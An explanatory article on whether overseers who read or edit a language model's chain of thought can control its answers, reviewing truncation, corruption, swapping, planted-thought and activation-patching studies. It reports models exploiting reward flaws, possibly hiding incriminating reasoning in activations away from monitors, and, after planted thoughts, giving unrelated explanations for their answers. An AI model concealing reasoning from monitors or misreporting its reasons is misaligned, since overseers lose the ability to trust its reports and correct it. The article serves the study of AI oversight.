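# Whether monitoring an AI model's reasoning gives overseers control over its outputs

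## What would it mean to control a model's output through its reasoning?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate text, usually called chain of thought or simply reasoning, before it answers a question or takes an action. This text may include arithmetic, a plan, a list of options or a remark about the instructions, and most of it is in ordinary language. Writing it helps models with hard problems. Overseers, the people or systems responsible for what a model does, also read it for errors and signs of misbehaviour. Often the reader is a monitor, a person or program (commonly another language model) that reads the reasoning, the output or both and flags problems.

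If a model's reasoning leads to its answer, an overseer who finds a mistake in the reasoning could correct it and expect a better answer. Whether the answer improves depends on how the model gets from the written reasoning to the answer.

### How a reasoning model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the prompt together with everything written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, and picks one. That token joins the text and the process repeats. The answer comes out of the same process as the reasoning. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of causal judgment, describes the whole output as one sequence z, with the reasoning tokens first and the answer tokens after them. For a prompt x, the probability of the sequence is

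P(z | x) = P(z₁ | x) · P(z₂ | x, z₁) · P(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) · …

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, group these factors into the probability of the reasoning given the prompt and the probability of the answer given the prompt and the reasoning. Summing over every piece of reasoning m that the model might write gives the chance of an answer y:

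P(y | x) = Σₘ P(m | x) · P(y | m, x)

Only the last factor matters to an overseer. It contains m, so a different reasoning text can produce a different answer. It also contains x, because the model still has the prompt when it writes the answer, but the network need not use both. If y has the same probability whatever m is, the model is in effect taking its answer from the prompt, and editing the reasoning changes nothing. At the other extreme, the prompt has no further effect on the answer once the reasoning is in place. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, note that a token can depend on any tokens to its left, so the architecture allows both patterns and any mixture of them. Experiments are needed to determine which one a given model follows on a given task.

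A model can reason at several points during a task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, describes models such as gpt-5.5 that reason before and between pieces of visible output, and between tool calls (requests to outside programs such as a search engine). An overseer could step in at each stretch of reasoning, many of which are followed by an action. In the guide's example of a multi-step conversation, the input and output of each step carry over to the next, but the reasoning tokens are discarded. Changing the reasoning at one step can then affect later steps only through the output it led to.

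### Reading, stopping and redirecting

An overseer who reads a model's reasoning learns about it, and one who can also stop the run or block the action at the end of it has a veto. More ambitiously, the overseer can try to redirect the model by editing its reasoning and letting it continue, to get a different output.

Research on human oversight distinguishes knowledge from influence. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four things an effective overseer needs: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. They argue that someone with the knowledge but no causal power could only watch a risk materialise. They also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that seem to influence the system but make no relevant difference, such as a stop button that does not work. Gaube,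 Langer and colleagues (2026) build on that account in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their framework, monitoring supplies the knowledge, while intervention requires the opportunity, capability and resources to stop, override or modify what the system does. They write that poor design can create an illusion of human control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

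Editable reasoning could turn out to be a pseudo-option of this sort. The interface would accept and log an overseer's change, but the model would give the same answer it would have given without it.

Overseers who can read a model's reasoning can't necessarily use it to redirect the model. A barometer's needle forecasts rain because falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the rain, so pushing the needle back to "fair" doesn't change the weather. Written reasoning can work the same way. If a prompt pushes the network towards both an action and a sentence announcing it, the sentence is an excellent warning, but deleting it may leave the action just as likely.

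An overseer can stop a model even if its written reasoning does not affect its output, because stopping acts on the run or its result, for example by closing the session or blocking a payment. The warning has to arrive in time, and the switch has to work. Overriding the output, as when a person replaces the model's answer with their own, also acts on the result and so does not depend on the reasoning affecting the output. Redirecting the model by changing its reasoning works only if the reasoning text is one of the causes of the output and the overseer knows which change will produce the output they want.

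### The causal diagram and a definition of control

This can be stated precisely with a diagram of three variables: the prompt (X), the reasoning (M) and the output (Y). One arrow runs from X to M, since the model writes its reasoning in response to the prompt, and another runs from M to Y. Together they make M a mediator, a variable through which an input affects an output. A third arrow, the direct route, runs from X to Y and represents the prompt's influence on the output that doesn't pass through the written reasoning.

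The two paths can differ in strength, and *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) measures them separately by mixing and matching questions and reasoning. One question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and it comes with reasoning whose conclusion is that the two represent different elements. A second question replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and the conclusion of its reasoning is that the gods share similar roles. If the model receives the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning, any change in its answer comes through M, and the average change over many such pairs is the indirect effect. Pairing the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning changes only X, so the resulting change in the answer, likewise averaged, is the direct effect.

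Swaps like these are interventions, which can be written with the do-operator from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. The expression do(M = m∗) means that someone sets the reasoning to m∗ instead of letting the model write it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) does this almost literally. A model looks at a scene, writes a block of thinking and then gives a navigation decision. The experimenters replace the block with a fixed text that concludes in favour of a right turn, even where the scene shows a straight path or a left turn. They took the text from the model's own earlier outputs, so its style is not unusual for the model. Nothing else changes, so a shift in the decisions must come from the replacement text.

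Setting the reasoning differs from observing it. In ordinary runs, reasoning that favours a right turn will mostly precede a right turn, even if the reasoning has no effect on the turn, because the scene influences both. In an intervention, the overseer supplies the reasoning regardless of what the prompt would have led the model to write, which cuts the arrow from the prompt (X) to the reasoning (M).

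For a fixed prompt, observing m∗ in a model's reasoning and inserting it there differ less than they may seem to. The network computes its next token from the preceding text, so the probability of the answer is the same whoever wrote m∗, as long as the text is identical token for token. But the model may almost never write m∗ on that prompt. Records of ordinary runs then contain no examples of what follows m∗, so someone has to insert it and observe the result.

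Outcome control, or plain "control" from here on, is an overseer's ability to bring about a chosen output by changing the reasoning. For a prompt x, a chosen output y∗ and an edited reasoning m∗, its size is

control = P(Y = y∗ | X = x, do(M = m∗)) − P(Y = y∗ | X = x)

The second term is the chance of getting y∗ when the overseer makes no edit. A difference near 1 means the edit reliably produces an output that would rarely occur without it. Zero means the edit doesn't change the chance of getting y∗, and a negative value means the edit makes y∗ less likely.

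The closest published measure is the average treatment effect that Fu and colleagues use. In the letters above, this is E(Y | do(M)) − E(Y), the average result with the intervention minus the average without it. When they intervene on the reasoning, they replace it with randomised chains and check whether accuracy falls. This tests whether the reasoning text affects the answer at all, but control also requires being able to produce a particular answer. A scrambled chain might turn a right answer into any of several wrong ones without helping an overseer get the one they wanted.

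If an output already occurs in nine runs out of ten, its frequency can rise by only 0.1, so raw figures from different models or tasks are not directly comparable. Fu and colleagues address the same problem by dividing each effect by the largest effect possible. In their example, one model falls from 0.9 to 0 under an intervention and another falls from 0.7 to 0, so the raw differences are unequal even though the intervention worked completely on both.

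The other issue is that some edits are too easy. An overseer could append "therefore the answer is y∗" to the reasoning, and a model that copies this line would score well on the formula. But the overseer would already have to know the answer, and could have overridden the output directly. Editing is useful when the overseer knows only that one step is wrong and relies on the model to work out what follows from the corrected step.

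### A worked example

Suppose a model grades a school essay with a checklist, giving one point each for a clear thesis, cited evidence, and an answer to an objection. The model writes "yes, yes, no" and then the grade, 2. A teacher reads the checklist, finds that the fourth paragraph does answer an objection, changes the last item to "yes", and has the model write the grade again. The checklist now adds up to 3, but the model may write either 3 or 2.

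Two causal structures would explain the two results.

| Structure | Grade with the model's own checklist | Grade after the teacher's change |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: the essay determines the checklist, and the checklist determines the grade | 2 | 3 |
| Common cause: the essay determines the checklist and, separately, the grade | 2 | 2 |

Before the teacher steps in, the two cases are indistinguishable because the checklist and the grade agree in both, and could keep agreeing for a thousand essays. The names "causal chain" and "common cause" come from Fu and colleagues, who describe the model as really reasoning in the first case and as explaining an answer it already holds in the second. They think actual language models most likely do a mixture of both.

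With a mixture the teacher gets odds. Say that she has the model write the grade 100 times without any edit, letting it fill in the checklist afresh each time, and gets a 3 in 10 of them, because now and then the model spots the answered objection by itself. With her edit in place she gets a 3 in 40 runs out of 100. Her control over the grade is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Under a pure chain all 100 edited runs would give a 3 and the figure would be 0.90, the most that this baseline allows. Under a pure common cause the edited runs would still give a 3 only 10 times, and her control would be nil. (With a long rubric there is a further possibility, that the model tried to follow the edit and got the sum wrong.)

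She can still withhold the model's grade of 2 or write the 3 herself, whichever structure holds.

### Two hopes for readable reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, makes the best-known case for monitoring. It argues that models which reason in human language give overseers a rare opportunity, because a monitor can look for the intent to misbehave before the misbehaviour happens. The overseer can then block a flagged response, replace it with a safer action or review it in more depth.

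They give two reasons why the text should be informative. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information within a single step moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A model can return a late result to the early layers only by writing it down as a token and reading it back in. The text therefore serves as working memory, and a sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through it at some point. The second is propensity. Models tend to reason aloud even when they could manage without the text, and those that exploit a flaw in their reward function or follow a planted instruction often write that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". Developers also reward reasoning models mainly for their final answers and don't directly supervise the reasoning, so it can contain things that a model has learned to keep out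 of its output.

The necessity argument is also somewhat relevant to redirecting. If a model cannot do a task without writing things down, then something in M must feed into Y. But an overseer cannot tell from this which sentences in M affect Y, and Korbak and colleagues warn that other relevant reasoning may not be written down. They propose reading and stopping, but discuss changing the reasoning as a way to measure whether the text matters and as a possible form of training.

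"Chain of Thought Monitorability" acknowledges that monitoring, like every other known method of oversight, will miss some misbehaviour. A model may do the incriminating part of its reasoning in its activations, the numbers inside the network, and write only harmless text. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. The paper also calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile, because further training could pull the text away from readable English, pressure to make the text look good could make it less honest, and new architectures might not need it. It recommends using monitoring alongside other safety work, never as a replacement.

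In that paper, Korbak and colleagues hope that monitoring will give developers early warning. They want frontier companies to measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can infer a given property of a model's behaviour from the information available to it, to publish the results, and to weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For this purpose, M has to be informative about Y but does not have to cause it.

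People who build models into working procedures often hope instead for outcome control. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) examines pipelines in which a model must fill in a rubric, a checklist or a set of verification queries before it gives a decision. It reports that these pipelines are attractive because practitioners "expect to inspect, edit, and override" the intermediate steps. A doctor would correct one item on a diagnostic checklist, or a teacher one score in a rubric, and the decision would follow from the corrected version. The paper tests whether models' decisions do follow such edits.

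Editing a model's reasoning requires access to the text the model continues from, which not every user has. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users of hosted models such as o3 and o4-mini see only a summary of the reasoning. Anyone can download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss models and access their raw reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to manage it. A hospital that wanted its doctors to edit a model's reasoning would need that kind of access, or a pipeline that puts the checklist in the visible output. The reasoning would also need to strongly influence the diagnosis. Otherwise, the patient's file could contain a corrected checklist item alongside a diagnosis that the model took directly from the original notes.

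## Does the written reasoning cause the answer, or only accompany it?

Observing a model's reasoning and answers is not enough to tell whether the reasoning causes the answers, so researchers intervene and see whether the answer changes. They cut the reasoning short, write a mistake into it, swap in the reasoning from another question, insert a thought, or overwrite the network's internal values at the point where the model states a step. These interventions test different claims about the causal effect of the reasoning (M) on the output (Y), which is one reason published results seem to contradict each other.

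### Cutting the reasoning short or corrupting it

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced two of the simplest tests of faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produces the output. They had an assistant model with 175 billion parameters reason through multiple-choice questions from eight collections, 100 times per question. It usually wrote three to six sentences. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after the first sentence, after the second, and so on, and asked for the answer immediately. If the model wrote five sentences but gives the same answer after only the first, it did not need the other four to reach that answer.

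*LIFT* (2025), a paper on faithfulness training, turns truncation into a score. For a question q, reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ and an answer a, the score of step i is

sᵢ = log P(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log P(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

A score near zero means that the answer was already about as probable before step i as it is after the full text. A high score means that step i and the steps after it together made the answer more probable, but it does not show how much each one contributed. Cutting has the advantage of leaving only the model's own writing. An inserted step may be one the model would never have written, and the model may then react to the step's oddness instead of its content.

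How much the reasoning affected the answer depended heavily on the type of question. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the model often didn't reach its final answer until the last two steps were in place.

In the corruption test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. The error clearly influenced the answer, but the altered sentence implies 6%, not 4.67%. A changed answer therefore shows that the model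 did not ignore the text, but a stricter test is needed to show that an edit determines which answer the model gives. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model keeps writing after the error and may correct it before answering.

Written reasoning might also improve answers in ways unrelated to its ordinary meaning. The extra tokens let the network do more computation, and the exact wording could carry information that a human reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues tested the first possibility by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, but the dots brought no gain in accuracy. They tested the second by having a model paraphrase the reasoning, and the paraphrases worked about as well as the originals. Where the text does affect this model's answers, it therefore seems to do so through its ordinary meaning. The researchers add that they could not confirm that the text describes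 the network's internal process, because they had no independent view of that process.

### Swapping reasoning between questions

Truncating or corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the question, so these tests cannot show how much the question affects the answer directly. In a mediation analysis of twelve models, Paul and colleagues exchanged questions, such as those about Vulcan and Neptune, and measured both the direct path and the path through the reasoning by how much accuracy dropped after the exchange.

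On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell 56.3 percentage points when it received the reasoning for an altered problem, but only 1.0 point when the problem changed and the reasoning stayed the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell 21.0 points when the reasoning changed and 30.0 when the problem changed, so the stronger model relied more on the problem than ChatGPT did. GPT-4's reliance on each also varied by task. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell 40.0 points when the reasoning changed and 22.2 when the question changed. Paul and colleagues also report that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it counterfactual reasoning.

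These are averages over a task, so they do not identify which sentence in the reasoning matters. Swapped reasoning also tends to be off-policy (text the model would not have written at that point), because it discusses one god under a question about another. For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, so those results show how a small model responds to text it did not write.

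### Planting a thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues tried something closer to what an overseer might do in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (March 2026). They asked three open models for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests for which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. Then they inserted a short hint into the model's reasoning section, worded as the model's own thought, and let the model continue from it.

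Every hint called for leaving out the expected item. An "extreme" hint gave a hateful reason, for example that Einstein is human and the writer hates humans. A "plausible" hint gave a milder reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The experiment produced 100 answers for each combination of request, model and condition, or 45,000 lists in total. Whenever there was a hint, the researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

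| Model | Expected item appears, no hint | With extreme hint | With plausible hint | Model discloses extreme hint | Model discloses plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

When the chosen output is a list without the expected item, the extreme hint makes Qwen3-235B produce it 91.9% of the time, up from 0.2%. That is control of about 0.92, close to the maximum. This could not happen if the model's written reasoning had no effect on its answer.

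The conditions favoured a strong effect, though. The hint names the outcome, so the model has nothing to work out. Great scientists also have no single correct list, so little in the prompt counteracts the hint. Hao and colleagues show that the written reasoning (M) can strongly affect the answer (Y), but their hints do not test whether a model works out what follows from a corrected step.

Their follow-up question bears on whether overseers can find out what influenced a model by asking it. Under extreme hints, the models disclosed the planted thought in fewer than one in ten answers overall. They mostly gave unrelated reasons, such as a preference for scientists who made their main contributions in the 20th century. An answer counted as disclosure only if it restated the hint's rationale and attributed the decision to it, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Even so, a model's later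 explanation is poor evidence of what caused its answer.

In a smaller comparison, Hao and colleagues put the same hint in either the user's prompt or the model's reasoning. The model wrote that the user wanted Lincoln left out when the hint was in the prompt, but wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" when it was in the reasoning. The model can therefore describe the same hint as someone else's request or as its own plan, depending on where the hint appears.

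### Overwriting the numbers inside the network

All of these tests change text that the model can read. A model may continue from an altered step even if it would have reached its answer some other way in an undisturbed run, so the tests may not show how it normally reaches that answer. Activation patching changes the model's internal activations and leaves the text as it was. Researchers record the activations during one run and copy them into another run at a chosen layer and position.

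Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used it in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (September 2026). They gave small models lists of facts about made-up names and asked questions that take two to six lookups. Suppose Blick's teacher is Grunkum, Grunkum's neighbour is Tarvo, and Selp's neighbour is Dorn. When asked for the neighbour of Blick's teacher, the model writes "Grunkum" as its first step and answers "Tarvo". In a second run, the researchers change one fact in the prompt so that Blick's teacher is Selp, and the model writes "Selp" as its first step.

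The researchers copy the activations from where "Selp" appears in the second run to where "Grunkum" appears in the first, then let the first run continue. Its text still reads "Grunkum", so if the model answers "Dorn", the content stored at that position must have influenced the answer. Because the names are made up, the model can't have remembered the answer from training. The researchers also know in advance which answer the patch should produce, so they can distinguish a step's influence from damage caused by the patch, which could lead to any wrong answer.

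In Qwen3-4B, patching a stated step at layer 8 of 36 produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were patched at a random position. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt instead flipped the answer 83% of the time, which is a rough upper limit for the method. The effect of patching the stated step disappeared by layer 20. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this to mean that the later text draws on the stated step in the early and middle layers, after which changing it makes no difference.

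They also ran an ordinary text-editing test on the same items, replacing the name in the written step and letting the model continue, which produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Item by item, the answer flipped only under text editing on 111 items and only under patching on 14. The gap between the tests was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 percentage points for problems with two lookups, compared with 6.6 for those with six. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its reasoning, and that users should treat its scores as upper bounds.

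An overseer edits text, so 88.2% is closer to the control an overseer would have on these problems, while 76.9% is closer to how often the step does its apparent job when nobody interferes. Some of the gap may also come from the method, because made-up names can differ in length, and a patch then covers only part of a name.

The result was weaker in the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, where patching worked for 68% of the steps in two-lookup problems but only 30% in six-lookup problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane studied two small models from one family on a synthetic task. They kept only runs that were correct and in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller. They warn that maths, code and other natural reasoning may behave differently.

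Text editing does not always give the higher figure. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step. When they changed a digit in one step, for example turning 511 + 30 into 611 + 30, the next number followed the change 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the end, where the model only had to copy the finished sum from its reasoning, it gave the altered sum about half the time and the original sum otherwise.

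When Kang and colleagues made the swap inside the network, between layers 5 and 19, the altered value carried through to the answer much more often. Swaps before or after those layers mostly left the original result in place. They suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and the network then takes its answer from elsewhere, while a change in the middle layers comes too late for the network to do this. Text editing gave a higher figure for lookups than for addition. The most likely reason is that GPT-OSS-20B can probably add two such numbers without writing anything down, whereas a small model following a chain of made-up names has fewer other ways to reach the answer.

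Kang and colleagues conclude that a written step may influence the answer in an ordinary run but stop influencing it once someone edits the step, so the test changes what it was meant to measure. This matters less for an overseer's control, because the overseer's edit would set off the same reaction. But if an edit fails to change the answer, that doesn't prove the original reasoning had no influence.

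### Answers that bypass the text

The most sweeping negative claim comes from Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), who argue in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, from February 2026, that answers are often causally independent of the reasoning. They call this causal bypass. Their test copies activations from a run without reasoning over the part of the network's state that holds the reasoning, and measures the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. They compare this fall (Δ_reasoning) with the fall from patching an equal number of random positions (Δ_control):

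influence = max(0, Δ_reasoning − Δ_control) / (Δ_reasoning + Δ_control)

A value of 0 means erasing the reasoning did no more harm than erasing random positions, and 1 means all the harm came from the reasoning. Four of the eight items scored 0, including both general-knowledge questions, while one logic problem reached 0.56.

This is weak evidence for a general claim. The main test used only eight prompts and a half-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The paper's summary figures, a mean of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, do not match its table of items, which averages 0.142 and includes the 0.56. The reference answers had log-probabilities between about −12 and −25, so the test tracked exact strings that the model was very unlikely to produce. The scores are also averages over all layers, but four items reached the maximum of 1 in particular groups of layers. This fits the lookup experiment,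 where patching had a large effect early in the network and none later, so averaging over layers would have made that effect look modest too.

Better evidence comes from experiments that look for the answer before the reasoning starts. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (March 2026), Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso put four kinds of yes-or-no questions to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One kind asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They then subtracted the average activations for runs that ended in "no" from the average for runs that ended in "yes". This gave a direction in the model's activation space, and they scored new runs by how closely their activations aligned with it.

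On anachronisms and on questions about acceptable behaviour, the score was higher for a run that would end in "yes" than for one that would end in "no" at least 98% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On logical deduction, the figure was 69% to 88%. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on that task, which suggests that the models were working out more of the answer as they wrote.

Predicting the answer from this direction doesn't show that it causes the answer, so Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along it while the model wrote. Answers often flipped, and more often than when they pushed equally hard in random directions. Sometimes the reasoning changed to suit the new answer. Asked about a sports sentence, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and based its answer on that. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct and the answer contradicted it.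 One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In these cases the written reasoning did not contribute to the change in the answer. But the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote the answer itself, and they acknowledge that this may have partly influenced the choice of the last word.

Editing a model's reasoning can still change an answer that the model settled on early. Cox and colleagues also tested this on answers that the models had got right. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Answers changed far more often when they instead made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, the misleading reasoning changed 52% to 78% of answers, compared with 2% to 14%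 for the ellipsis.

The models did not need the reasoning on that task, but contradictory reasoning could still change their answers. Removing the reasoning tests only whether M is necessary for the usual answer. An overseer wants to know whether M can produce a different answer, and substitution tests that. Results from removal alone will therefore understate control on tasks like this one.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to deliberate before answering, behave differently. In GPT-OSS-20B, the answer was harder to read off in advance on every task except anachronisms, and pushing along the direction had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models compute more of the answer in the written reasoning. However, they tested only one such model, and their method of pushing may not suit it.

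### Difficulty, size and whether the prompt is enough

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), Jia and Mu attribute most of the variation to difficulty. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, made one step wrong, deleted the steps after it and had the model continue. They sorted the continuations into three types. In silent bypass, the model reaches the right answer as if the wrong step were absent. In self-correction, it points out the error and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the wrong step to a wrong answer.

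The table shows the share of error propagation for three models on grade-school maths (GSM8K), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH). Each model's ordinary accuracy is in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
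| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

In Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on the benchmarks where the model does worse. But the type of error also varied, because the researchers altered numbers and operations on GSM8K and inserted false claims on MMLU and BBH. To separate the effects of difficulty and error type, they also tested false claims on GSM8K, which spread in only 6.5% of cases, and altered numbers in a hard BBH arithmetic task, which spread in 64.5%. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model, and the type of alteration for 0.8%. Their cleanest comparison is between MMLU subjects, which share the same format. Errors spread in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts.

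The choice of edit can matter more than one would infer from the 0.8%. On the hard arithmetic task, altered numbers, which enter the calculation, spread in 64.5% of cases, while false claims, which only assert something about the result, spread in 18.6%. Errors a quarter of the way into the reasoning spread in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way in, partly because an early error has more steps left to affect.

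A language model labeled each recovery as a bypass or a self-correction, but the share labeled as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four sets of instructions. The error propagation label is more stable because it requires a wrong final answer, though on BBH the scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. In a random sample, human annotators found error propagation in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found it in 15% of MMLU cases and no GSM8K cases, so the trend remains but is weaker.

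Part of the trend may also reflect fragility. On a hard problem, a model is already close to failing, and any disturbance may lead it to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu found that words from the altered step reappeared more often in continuations that went wrong, which suggests that the models used its content. But their test, unlike the lookup experiment, did not require the wrong answer to be the one that the altered step implied.

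That experiment found a different pattern. Qwen3-4B relied on its stated steps about equally at every length, with patching succeeding in 75% to 79% of cases from two lookups to six. Qwen3-1.7B relied on them less as problems grew longer, the opposite of what Jia and Mu's results suggest. Different scoring criteria explain some of the discrepancy. If a weak model gives an unrelated answer after a step is changed, Jia and Mu count it as error propagation, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count it as a failure to reach the target. The studies also differ in what makes a problem difficult. Extra lookups lengthen the chain without making any link harder, and the model can't recall the answer from memory even on the shortest problem. In Jia and Mu's exam subjects, low accuracy can mean that the model has no firm answer without the written reasoning.

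Jia and Mu's table suggests that a model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how far errors spread. Errors spread less for Llama on GSM8K than for Gemma on MMLU, even though Llama solves barely half of its problems and Gemma answers three-quarters of its questions correctly. A maths problem states all its numbers in the prompt, so a model that can do the sum can redo it even if a step in the reasoning is wrong. An exam question about an obscure fact doesn't contain the information needed to check the reasoning in this way.

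Model size alone is no better an explanation. Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion on seven of eight collections of questions. On addition problems, reasoning affected the answer less as models grew and as the sums became easier. Larger models can more often answer correctly without reasoning, so the same task is relatively easier for them. But in the lookup experiment the larger model relied more on its written reasoning, and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B complied with planted thoughts at similar rates despite a roughly thirtyfold difference in size. Training also matters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was distilled from a reasoning model, let few errors spread even on tasks where it was usually wrong, and the researchers attributed this to its habit of checking its own steps.

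The results depend more on whether the model can solve the problem from the prompt alone than on the model's size. If it can, removing the reasoning has little effect on the answer, and a single bad step often has little effect either. Lanham and colleagues found an exception in LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil-service exam. Reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point, from 42% to 43%, but truncating it changed the answer more often than on any other dataset except AQuA. The model had no secure answer without the reasoning, so the text changed its answers without making them much more accurate.

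The anachronism task is an exception in the other direction. Cox and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on it, and Jia and Mu tested the same model on GSM8K. The model answers 87% of the anachronism questions correctly without reasoning and solves a similar share of GSM8K problems with reasoning. Altering one step of its GSM8K reasoning misled it in 3.9% of cases, but misleading reasoning about anachronisms changed 70% of its answers. Cox and colleagues made only small edits, such as negations and swapped words, but the edited reasoning as a whole implied the opposite answer. Jia and Mu altered one step and let the model continue writing, with the original numbers still in the prompt. The effect of an edit may depend more on whether the reasoning as a whole then supports another answer than on how easy the task is.

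Reasoning text that has no effect on a model's answer can still be an accurate report of it. Jia and Mu measured what happens after someone alters the text. Their experiment therefore does not support their conclusion that, because the model does not depend on its reasoning on easy tasks, that reasoning carries no signal for a monitor.

### When the reasoning comes before the action

One experiment shows a causal link in systems that act in the physical world. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* replaced a model's reasoning in a navigation task with a fixed text arguing for a right turn, and the model's F1 score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. F1 combines how often the model's decisions are correct with how many of the correct decisions it finds. The camera image still showed the correct direction, but in most cases the model still made the wrong decision.

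The conclusion is explicit in the replacement text, as it was in the hint about Einstein, so this too is an easy case for control. A fall in the score shows only that decisions became wrong. The share of those decisions that were right turns would better measure whether the text determined the outcome. The researchers claim only that reasoning placed between observation and action can alter what the system does, not that it is the sole source of the decision.

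Their proposed remedy, decide-then-explain, has the model output its action first and write the explanation afterwards. Because the action is already chosen, editing the explanation gives no control over it. This order gave better results than reasoning first across driving and robot manipulation, although reasoning before the action still helped weaker models. The comparison is confounded because the models were also trained under different orders, but it gives developers a practical reason to put the explanation after the action, where nobody can use it to steer the model.

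## If an overseer corrects the reasoning, does the answer follow?

A correction succeeds only if the model's new answer is the one the corrected step implies, but on most tasks nobody can say exactly which answer that is. For example, if a doctor corrects one line of a model's notes on a patient, several diagnoses may still be reasonable. Somov and colleagues avoid this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the decision from the intermediate text, so every edit has one right outcome.

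### Four tasks with a fixed rule

In each task, the model first fills in a short structure, which is the reasoning (M), and then makes a decision, which is the output (Y). The rule, C, maps each structure m to the decision it implies, C(m).

| Benchmark | Input | Structure the model writes | Decision | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's answer to a chemistry question | Checklist of 6–8 true-or-false items | Grade | Flip an item |
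| AVeriTeC | A claim, with questions and evidence about it | Yes-or-no answers to 1–7 questions | Supported or refuted | Flip an answer |
| TabFact | A statement and a table of data | Formal query over the table | True or false | Swap a column or operator |
| CRUXEval | A short Python function and an input | Line-by-line record of the variables | The function's output | Change a variable's value |

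Somov and colleagues ran 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters on these tasks, then edited the structure each model had filled in. If the structure was wrong, they replaced it with the reference version (a correction). If it was right, they changed it to imply a different decision (a counterfactual edit). They then gave the model the task again, with the edited structure as the beginning of its own reply, so it only had to add the decision. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

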